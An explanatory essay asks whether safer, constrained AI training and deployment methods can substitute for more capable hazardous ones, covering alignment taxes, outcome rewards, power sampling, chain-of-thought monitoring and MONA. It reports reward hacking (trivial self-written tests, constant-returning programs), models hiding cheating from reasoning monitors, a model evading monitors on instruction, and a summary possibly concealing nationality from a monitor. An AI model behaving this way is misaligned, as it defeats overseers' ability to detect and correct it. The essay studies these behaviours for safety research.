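# Can safer, more constrained AI methods replace more capable but hazardous ones?

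## The question, and what counts as a substitute

Many proposals in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, would restrict what a system can do. The system might be limited to planning one step ahead, allowed to answer questions but never act, or built without knowledge of virology. People who make such proposals usually also make a substitution claim, which is that the constrained method works well enough for a stated purpose that nobody needs the hazardous one. Hazard here means the capacity of a method or system to cause serious harm through misuse, error or unintended goals.

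Biologists already face a version of this choice. They can use an AI system to propose experiments and carry them out themselves, or they can connect the system to robots and let it run the laboratory.

Co-Scientist, which Google researchers built on the company's Gemini language model, proposes candidates for scientists to test. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used it to search a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, they gave its 30 top-ranked candidates to oncologists, who picked five for testing. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the dish. That rate reflects the oncologists' choices as well as the system's ranking, and the team warns that results in cell lines do not guarantee success in patients.

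*GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI connected its language model GPT-5 to robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a firm that builds automated laboratories. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran it, and the model used the data to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, the cost of making one test protein was 40% below the previous best. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that takes requests in ordinary language. Its AI components search the literature, plan a procedure, write the code for the instruments, run it, and revise the plan when the yield is too low. In a later demonstration, AutoDNA stored data in DNA and read it back in 11,382 hardware operations,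 according to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026).

The two ways of working are closer than these numbers suggest. OpenAI says that its project still needed people to improve protocols and handle reagents. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that people at AutoDNA built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, helped after some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. GPT-5 also completed only six rounds, so a scientist required to approve each one would have signed six times. The speed therefore came mostly from the robots and very little from skipping approval. But each approval would have covered about 6,000 mixtures on average, too many for anyone to read carefully, so approval of that sort might take little time and also be close to worthless. An AI's control of the laboratory equipment also does not make its findings true. *Embodied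 AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of such systems, treats proposing an experiment, executing it and validating the result as separate responsibilities.

### Models, rewards and agents

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the process that adjusts them. A language model first learns to predict text, which produces a base model. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries something, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and training makes higher-reward behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result of a task, so a program that passes its tests earns the reward even if the model got it right by luck.

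A well-known weakness of outcome rewards is reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer did not want. It happens because the designer measures something other than what they want, and training pushes towards whatever is measured. For example, the test protein in the GPT-5 experiment glows green, which makes it easy to measure. If a system were trained with brightness as its reward, it could learn to add a fluorescent dye, which would raise the reading without producing more protein.

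This matters for any comparison between a safer and a riskier method. Suppose the unrestricted system in the imaginary laboratory reaches a brightness of 100, with 60 from protein and 40 from dye, while a restricted system reaches 75, all from protein. The restricted system scores 25% lower on the training reward, which is total brightness, but gets 25% more brightness from protein. In other cases, a lower reward doesn't prove that the other system cheated, because the restricted system may really perform worse. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the intended result with a test that neither system trained on.

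An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps towards a goal. A tool AI only answers, predicts or recommends, and leaves action to people. Engineers also use "agent" for a component inside a larger program. Co-Scientist consists of several such components, which generate hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Its final output is advice, so it works as a tool AI with respect to the laboratory. A scaffold, meaning ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools, can easily turn a tool AI into an agent by sending its recommendations straight to a robot.

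### Four conditions

The substitution claim contains four conditions, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The results suffice for the purpose. A ranked list of drugs is enough for a research group that wants a few candidates to test by hand. It is not enough for a project that depends on trying tens of thousands of mixtures, if the group has no robots: OpenAI estimates that an automated laboratory runs thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens.

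2. The hazard is lower. This depends on which hazard one has in mind. People at the bench catch some errors. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, GPT-5 tried to fit so many reagents into one design that it set the volume of water below zero, and Ginkgo's robot technicians noticed and ran a slightly larger volume. Misuse is another matter, because a dangerous protocol on paper is still useful to a malicious reader who has a laboratory. Keeping the robots away from that reader removes part of the hazard, since automation replaces some of the practical skill that such work demands. But checks against error do not double as checks against misuse. AutoDNA simulates its instrument code before running it, which, as Turner observes, might catch a measurement on an empty instrument and does nothing to establish whether the experiment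 should happen at all.

3. The constraint still holds in use, and as capability grows. A scientist who reviews every proposal in the first month may approve them unread by the sixth. Someone may add the scaffold that turns the adviser into an agent. Or the proposals may become so intricate that the reviewer can no longer judge them, in which case the rule of human approval survives on paper and the protection has gone.

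4. Those who could build the riskier system choose the safer one. A method can work, lower the hazard and keep its constraint, and still prevent no harm if a competitor ignores it.

Evidence about one condition is little help in judging the others. A benchmark score helps show whether the results are good enough, but a reader who takes it as support for the whole claim is assuming that the other three conditions hold.

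### What the safer method costs

The alignment tax is the usual name for the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from using a safer method instead of a riskier one. "Alignment" is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and its spread to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum for alignment work, describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its usefulness. The entry says the real tax is probably somewhere in between, though some researchers argue that it can be negative. The entry also describes Christiano's distinction between making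 developers willing to pay the tax and reducing the tax.

A single figure for the tax obscures the differences between three kinds of competitiveness, which Kokotajlo (2020) distinguished in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or operate, and date-competitive to the extent that developers can have it sooner, or at least not much later. In his example, a project's system is twice as capable as its rival's and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build. That project loses if the first system past some level improves itself explosively and gives its owners control.

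Whether a safer method is an adequate substitute can also depend on the kind of competition it faces. Impact regularisation means modifying an AI system so that it avoids having large effects on the world. Kokotajlo guessed that it would be cheap, fairly quick to develop and good enough to compete in a gradually accelerating economy, but very bad at advising leaders in a struggle for power, because such advice has to have large effects to be worth anything. He called these judgements "mere hot takes", and they concern methods that hardly existed in 2020, but the distinctions he drew are useful even if the guesses are wrong.

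*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) makes nearly the same distinctions from the developer's side: lost performance, the effort and expense of aligning the model, and the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one fit for release. One tax can be converted into another. If developers have to run the safer model twice on each task and keep the better attempt to match the riskier model, the performance tax becomes a doubling of the computing required.

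Conversion only works, however, where the safer method can do the task at all. Suppose two constrained systems each succeed on 90% of a set of tasks, while an unconstrained one succeeds on 100%. The first constrained system has a 90% chance on every task, so with a second, independent attempt and someone who can recognise a good answer, it succeeds 99% of the time. The second always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, so it stays at 90% even after a thousand attempts. The two have identical benchmark scores, but paying for more attempts improves only the first system's results. If the developer needs a task that the second system always fails, its average score is irrelevant.

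Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical account of a related question, namely which part of the tax larger models would remove. A language model represents its input internally as a list of *d* numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space of *d* dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction *v* in that space, of length 1, and that each capability has a direction too. The tax rate is then

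τ = ‖P *v*‖²,

where P projects *v* onto the space that the capability directions span. At τ = 0, training can shift the model towards safety and leave every capability alone. Young then splits the rate into two parts, τ = τ₀ + R(*d*). The term τ₀ comes from overlap that the data themselves impose, and no increase in size removes it. R(*d*) comes from crowding, because the model has to fit more features than it has dimensions. Under random packing it is roughly *m*/*d*, where *m* counts the capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident. It therefore shrinks as models grow, unless *m* grows just as fast.

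Developers could test this by plotting the loss on each task against model size and looking for tasks where the loss levels off. The theory needs such a test because Young does not count earlier experiments as evidence for it. He says they fit the theory, but other models of the trade-off would also fit them. Young reads τ = 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but the squaring in the definition of τ discards the sign. If safety and a single capability point in exactly the same direction, τ is 1, and the two rise together under Young's own equation for the trade-off. So τ is better read as a measure of how far safety and capability are entangled. Even a large τ₀ with the unfavourable sign would mean a lasting loss of capability, which is different from the safer method being unable to do a task.

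### Fixed and relative standards

How much worse a constrained system can be and still count as a substitute depends on the purpose. If it helps design a vaccine that protects people, it has met the purpose, even if a riskier system might have designed a slightly better one. But a company trying to win a market needs a product that beats whatever its rivals bring out.

The gap between these standards widens over time. If the safer method always trails the riskier one by two years, it will reach every fixed standard that the riskier method reaches, two years later, but it will never lead in a relative contest. For some purposes a two-year delay doesn't matter, but in an epidemic most of the deaths may occur in that time. A fixed standard can therefore include a deadline, and date-competitiveness then matters even without a rival.

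A method in a competitive race may also have to meet a fixed standard, whatever its rivals can do. Kokotajlo considered a scheme that trains AI systems to imitate people and then scales them up, and thought it weaker and more expensive than its competitors. He did not consider the weakness a problem in his scenario of explosive self-improvement, because the scheme would exceed the capability level at which that self-improvement begins.

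The same work may also have to meet both standards. Patients need a vaccine that works, while the firm selling it needs one that doctors prefer to the competing product. A constrained system could produce a vaccine that fully meets patients' needs, yet the firm's managers could still want the riskier system. Developers can therefore decline a constrained method even when its results are sufficient.

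### The constraints

Developers can constrain a system in at least seven ways:

- use less outcome reward, or none, and rely on what the base model learned from predicting text;
- reward each step according to an overseer's approval of it, the overseer being the person or system that judges the AI's actions, and ignore the eventual result, as in a method called MONA;
- limit how far the system may depart from behaviour that people already know, such as the behaviour of a base model;
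- build a predictor that has no goals of its own, as in the proposal called Scientist AI;
- keep the system to advice, and let a person approve anything that happens as a consequence;
- give up generality, the range of different tasks a single system can do, by building narrow systems or removing hazardous knowledge from broad ones;
- leave the agent capable and restrict its permissions, with guardrails, which are checks that can block an output or action as too risky.

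How much several of these methods give up depends on how much of modern models' capability comes from outcome rewards.

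## How much capability depends on rewarding outcomes

The most direct way to stop training from encouraging reward hacking is to stop rewarding outcomes. How much capability a developer would lose depends on whether those rewards give a base model new abilities or mostly make it use its existing ones more reliably. If they mostly improve reliability, a developer might get the same results from the base model by other means.

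### Training on checkable answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers now say little about how they train these models. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the training of the company's flagship model in a few sentences. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of how it trained an earlier model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

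DeepSeek started from a base model with 671 billion adjustable numbers, and from questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. Training then repeated one loop 10,400 times:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.
2. A program scores every attempt. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and adds a reward for correct formatting.
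3. The training procedure compares each attempt's score with the scores of the other attempts at the same question.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely.

The comparison in step 3 uses a simple formula. If *r* is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 attempts. Leave the formatting reward aside and suppose that 4 of the 16 are correct, with a reward of 1 each. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about the answer from that question. This is common on hard questions: if an attempt has a 2% chance of success, 72% of groups of 16 contain no success at all.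 The loop can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces now and then.

During the whole run, the model made about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek measured the effect on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. The average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The chains of thought also grew longer, with more checking and more changes of approach, although DeepSeek did not directly reward these habits.

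This model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released version, DeepSeek-R1, the company added example conversations and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, barely more than R1-Zero, which was trained on outcomes alone. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preference, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero scored 24.7%.

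DeepSeek chose not to use a neural reward model, a second model trained to score attempts, for reasoning tasks. It had seen that models learn to exploit reward models in large-scale RL, and retraining the reward model takes computing power and complicates the process. These objections apply equally to reward models that score final answers and those that score each reasoning step, so they are not evidence that rewarding steps is worse than rewarding results. DeepSeek did use a reward model for helpfulness, which no program can check. It used those rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because it had found that longer training on them may lead to reward hacking.

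### What the base model can already do

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% looks like a large loss for anyone who gives up outcome rewards. But it compares single attempts, and a base model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its fiftieth. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore compared models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. To estimate it, they drew *n* attempts per problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and computed the chance that a random selection of *k* includes a correct one:

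pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over the problems, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with about 7 billion adjustable numbers, on part of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. They used the same RL algorithm as DeepSeek and tested the model on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set.

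| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 RL steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 RL steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 RL steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

RL more than doubled the single-attempt scores. With 256 attempts the base model had caught up, and it was ahead on both sets once RL training reached 450 steps. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. The narrowing was not fully consistent. After 150 steps the trained model was slightly ahead on MATH500, and three of the six RL algorithms they tried slightly outscored the base model on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts. The gap was larger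 on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, where a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained counterpart by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

They also listed which problems each model solved. On the 30 AIME problems of 2024, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved.

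Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that looked easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of the rest. They could judge the base model on six of these problems, and it had produced at least one sound chain of thought for five of them. Luck is also a poor explanation for the programming results, since a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

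Reading the reasoning is not foolproof either. One of the two base-model responses that the paper prints as correct solves a problem about what a town's residents own. The response adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. An outcome reward would reinforce this response as strongly as one without mistakes.

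Distillation, which trains one model on the written solutions of a stronger one, gave a different result. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts, so Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns that RL did not. Distillation still relied on outcome rewards indirectly, because the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had learned from them. Even DeepSeek's base model may have benefited from other companies' training, since *DeepSeek-R1* mentions that the web pages the base model learned from included many answers written by OpenAI models.

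### Choosing among the attempts

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Over 256 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%. The repeated attempts make up for the model's weaker performance, but they take 256 times as much computation as a single attempt.

Real problems vary more than this. If the base model had had its average 10.2% chance of solving each Omni-MATH problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 256 attempts. It solved 69.1%, so its chance on roughly three in ten problems must have been far below average.

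Repeated sampling also requires a way to identify the correct answers. At a 2% success rate, 256 attempts contain about five correct answers and 251 wrong ones. A perfect checker accepts only the five. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers also lets through two or three of those on average, so about a third of the answers it accepts are wrong. Without a checker, one can take the most common answer, but this fails if a particular wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

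Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used the base model's own probabilities to decide which responses to favour, without a checker or further training. If the base model gives a whole response *y* the probability *p*(*y*), their method aims to draw responses in proportion to *p*(*y*)^α, with α above 1. This power distribution makes likely responses much more likely, on the theory that a base model's most probable responses tend to be correct.

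The usual way to make a model favour likely text is to lower its temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that the power distribution instead sharpens complete responses, which can reverse a choice. Suppose a model starts with A 40% of the time, after which only one continuation is possible. It starts with B 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response that begins with B has a probability of 6%. Sharpening the first token with α = 4 favours B, with a probability of about 84%. Sharpening complete responses with the same α favours A, with a probability of more than 99%, because each response that begins with B is much less likely than the one that begins with A.

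Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because that would require summing over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it by writing a response, rewriting it from a random point onwards, and accepting or rejecting the new version based on how probable it is compared with the old one. They report single-answer performance similar to that of a leading RL method, and sometimes better. If that held in general, developers could get much of the benefit of outcome rewards without giving the model a reward to hack.

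Later work found the method slow. *Power-SMC* (2026) calls the delay impractical for deployment and offers a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that the original method wastes computation because it picks at random where to start rewriting. The power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few points where several next tokens are about equally likely, so their version concentrates on those points.

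Speed does not help if the sharpened distribution favours the wrong responses. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model, with α = 4 and 160 rewriting steps per response. On AIME 2025 it scored 13.75%, against 9.58% for ordinary sampling and 13.33% for greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token each time. On the AIME problems of 2022 to 2024 it scored 10.00%, the same as ordinary sampling and below greedy decoding's 11.11%. The share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The test covered one small model on hard problems, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response, but power sampling seems to depend heavily on how good the base model already is at the task. Its largest gain over ordinary sampling here was about 4 points, compared with DeepSeek's 62 points on AIME.

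### Whether longer training adds abilities

The weak point in the claim that RL adds nothing new is its definition of "new". A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce almost any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, so they test only as many attempts as a laboratory could practically run, up to about a thousand. Training that raised a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two would only increase the chance of text the model could already produce, but for anyone who needed the solution it would be a new ability.

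The experiments were also small. The 450 steps in the table amount to about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of the number DeepSeek's model made, so larger runs might still overtake the base model. But the score at 256 attempts kept falling as training went on, which suggests that they would not.

Researchers at Nvidia reported the opposite trend. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model could solve some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was allowed. However, the starting model was a distilled copy of DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment shows what more RL adds to a model that already got much of its ability from RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues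 that RL can teach a model to solve problems its base model can't, if the training tasks follow a planned sequence.

These findings can all be true. A short training run on problems the model sometimes solves mostly reinforces solutions it can already find. A long run on varied tasks can build on earlier successes, because as the model becomes reliable at one skill, its attempts start to include successes at slightly harder ones, which training can then reinforce. The loss from giving up outcome rewards therefore seems likely to be small for tasks near the base model's existing abilities and to grow with distance from them. It is unclear how quickly the loss grows for the largest models, because these comparisons used far smaller ones.

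### Tasks without a checker, and long tasks

Repeated sampling replaces outcome rewards well where a reliable checker exists, as with code that has thorough tests. Outcome rewards also work best on these tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* describes dependable rewards as hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and a laboratory that can't tell good attempts from bad ones can't use repeated sampling to select the good ones either.

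RL has the advantage of needing the checker only during training, while a base model that relies on repeated attempts needs one every time someone asks it a question. Training on Omni-MATH more than doubled the Qwen model's single-attempt score on MATH500, a collection it had not trained on. Both collections consist of mathematics problems, though, so we can infer little about whether the training would improve, say, medical advice.

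Long agent tasks are harder for either approach. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time, so repeated attempts work well. At 50% per step, it completes the task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. A checker for every step would nearly eliminate this problem, because the model could retry each step until it passed, which would take about 40 tries in total. But few long tasks have such a checker, and some steps can't be undone, such as sending an email or running an experiment that uses up the sample.

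Outcome training has the same problem, because a model learns nothing when all 16 of its attempts at a task fail. Trainers have to start with easier versions of the task or reward parts of it. Slow evaluation is another obstacle. As of early 2025, DeepSeek had not applied RL extensively to software engineering for this reason, and its model showed no large improvement there.

Outcome rewards may nevertheless contribute most when training agents. An agent that acts and sees the result gets information that was not in the base model's training text, and Yue and colleagues suggest that such interaction could produce the new abilities they did not find. Their experiments all involved a single answer to a single question, so their result is not evidence that a base model could replace an agent that has learned from the consequences of its actions.

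### Keeping the written reasoning out of the reward

A developer can also make a smaller sacrifice, keeping outcome rewards but computing them without looking at the chain of thought, to protect monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. Before cheating on a programming task, a model often writes that it intends to.

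In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed cheating. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but its reasoning stopped revealing it. They recommended leaving the chain of thought free of strong training pressure and accepting the resulting loss, which they called a monitorability tax. The developer forgoes any improvement from correcting the reasoning directly and has to accept reasoning that may be ugly or hard to read.

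DeepSeek's pipeline shows how easily a reward can come to depend on a model's reasoning. DeepSeek scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored both the summary and the reasoning for harmlessness. It also rewarded chains of thought for staying in one language, which made them more readable but slightly lowered performance. More readable reasoning is easier to monitor, but it doesn't necessarily show accurately how the model reached its answer.

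A company may be willing to give up some capability to avoid grading chains of thought, and still grade them by accident. In some of the RL training for its recent models, OpenAI accidentally exposed chains of thought to the graders, which are language models that score transcripts. OpenAI investigated and found no clear sign that this had damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis.

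Monitoring can also get worse as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes there. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

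The system card describes two changes relevant to the tax. Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and keeping the chain of thought out of the reward doesn't help developers monitor reasoning that the model never writes down. Astra's control over its chain of thought also increased during RL training, which OpenAI had not seen in previous models. OpenAI was still investigating the cause, so it is too early to blame outcome rewards. But if they are responsible, a developer could follow Baker and colleagues' advice exactly and still lose the ability to monitor the model's reasoning.

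Astra's lower monitorability also makes evidence about its behaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so Astra's lower count could partly reflect less revealing reasoning. That probably can't explain the whole difference, since actions such as deleting data are visible without the reasoning. Less revealing reasoning is a more serious problem for detecting deliberate underperformance, which looks like an honest mistake when the reasoning doesn't show the intent.

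*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI has responded by adding other protections. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes training its frontier models without live internet access, measuring monitorability during training, and requiring a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

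## Training on approval of each step instead of final results

A developer who distrusts outcome rewards can still use reinforcement learning by having an overseer score each step of a task and reinforcing the steps that score well. How much protection this gives depends on how many later steps' scores count when training adjusts a step, and on what the overseer knows when scoring it.

### Process supervision

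Researchers call scoring each step "process supervision". *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Uesato and colleagues, who proposed it in 2022 for mathematical word problems, and to Lightman and colleagues, who studied it further in 2023. For example, a grader reading line by line could have caught the cancelling errors in the problem about the town's residents.

Grading every step by hand takes a lot of labour, and later researchers found ways to produce step scores automatically. If those scores are calculated from final results, they are still outcome rewards spread over the steps. If a second model does the grading, the model being trained may learn to exploit it, a risk that led DeepSeek to avoid reward models for reasoning tasks.

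Even if people score each step carefully, training that adds up the scores over the whole task still gives the model a reason to hack them. The model gains from an early step that makes high scores easier to earn later, as long as that step looks acceptable at the time. Farquhar and colleagues warn that training this way favours a process that looks good and also achieves a high outcome reward, which can make a bad process harder to detect.

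### Optimising one step at a time

Their alternative, developed at Google DeepMind, changes how training uses the scores. It is called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, where "myopic" means short-sighted. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a high reward depends on at least two actions that would not be enough separately, such as disabling a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have caught. It does not help against single-step hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward by itself.

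Ordinary RL pushes the model, in the situation *s*ᵢ that it faces at step *i*, towards the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + E[ Σ γ^(*j*−*i*) *r*(*s*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ) ],

where *r* is the reward for a single step, the sum runs over all later steps *j* up to the end of the task, and E is the average over the ways the task might continue. The discount γ, at most 1, can make distant rewards count for less. Because of the sum, an early action earns credit for every reward it later makes possible, whether by honest work or by sabotage.

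MONA removes the sum and adds a judgement:

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A model trained this way can still learn long plans, but it learns them because the overseer thought each step promising, not because the whole plan led to a high reward.

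Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the rating of the tests counts for a tenth as much as the share of them the program passes. Thorough tests are rated 0.9 and the program passes 70% of them, for a total of 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79. Trivial tests are rated 0.8 but the program passes them all, for a total of 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08. Ordinary RL reinforces trivial tests because their total is higher. MONA adjusts the first step using only the weighted test ratings, 0.09 and 0.08, so it reinforces thorough tests.

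Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it could raise the agent's reward. They find these incentives by diagramming what influences what and looking for paths from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the agent's objective. Under ordinary RL, the action affects the next situation, which affects the one after it, and so on to the last reward, so the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, the only paths run through the situation that the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has no control incentive over anything later.

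The theorem depends on the diagram having no arrow from later situations back to the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before scoring the action, that arrow exists and the incentive returns. Even without that arrow, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a bad action sound good. The theorem also concerns only what training rewards, so it does not rule out a trained model that hacks for some other reason.

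Two more theorems concern capability. If the approval for an action equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect after it, a perfectly optimised MONA agent collects at least as much reward as the expert from any starting point. This is because the agent chooses the action after which the expert would collect the most reward, and the expert's own choice is among its options. MONA can therefore outperform the expert, whereas a perfect imitator would only match them.

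According to the other theorem, MONA matches ordinary RL if the approval reflects the reward that the best possible strategy would collect. "Best" here means best according to the specified reward. If that reward encourages sabotage, the best strategy includes sabotage, and approval based on it would teach the MONA agent to commit it one step at a time. MONA's safety therefore comes from both the short horizon and an overseer whose judgement does not simply forecast the flawed reward.

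### Tests that a model writes for itself

The first of three experiments used the two-step programming task. The agent was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, trained on 649 problems and evaluated on 500. The agent first wrote tests, which a second copy of the model rated for validity and correctness. The second copy was not told to check whether the tests covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

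They trained the agent ten times with each method, using different random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also influenced how the agent learned to write tests.

After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL was heavily reward hacking. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. For the same problem, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary RL agent earned more training reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had trained on.

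The reason MONA avoided trivial tests is less obvious. A trivial test is correct, so a rater that judged only correctness would score it as highly as a thorough one, and MONA would not favour either. Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, about this. Lindner thought the rater probably had some bias towards more comprehensive tests, although it was not instructed to prefer them. He also expected that the model would start out writing reasonable tests and that nothing in MONA would push it away from them. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

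Lindner defended the rater as a fair model of a person who can't evaluate tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones odd. That is plausible, but it means the overseer must still slightly prefer good work to the first step of a hack. MONA's advantage is that the overseer can do this without knowing what the hack is.

### Loan decisions and a hidden nationality

In the second experiment, the agent read an invented loan application, summarised it, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor, another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, but built the data so that using it would pay:

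1. They marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, and "reject" otherwise.
2. They reversed a random 30% of these decisions.
3. They made every applicant with a final "accept" Welsh and every applicant with a final "reject" English.

Cash flow therefore predicts the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relies on cash flow can average at most

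0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The other details, such as age and occupation, carry no information about the decision, so an average clearly above 0.4 is evidence that the summary conveys nationality, even if nobody can find it there.

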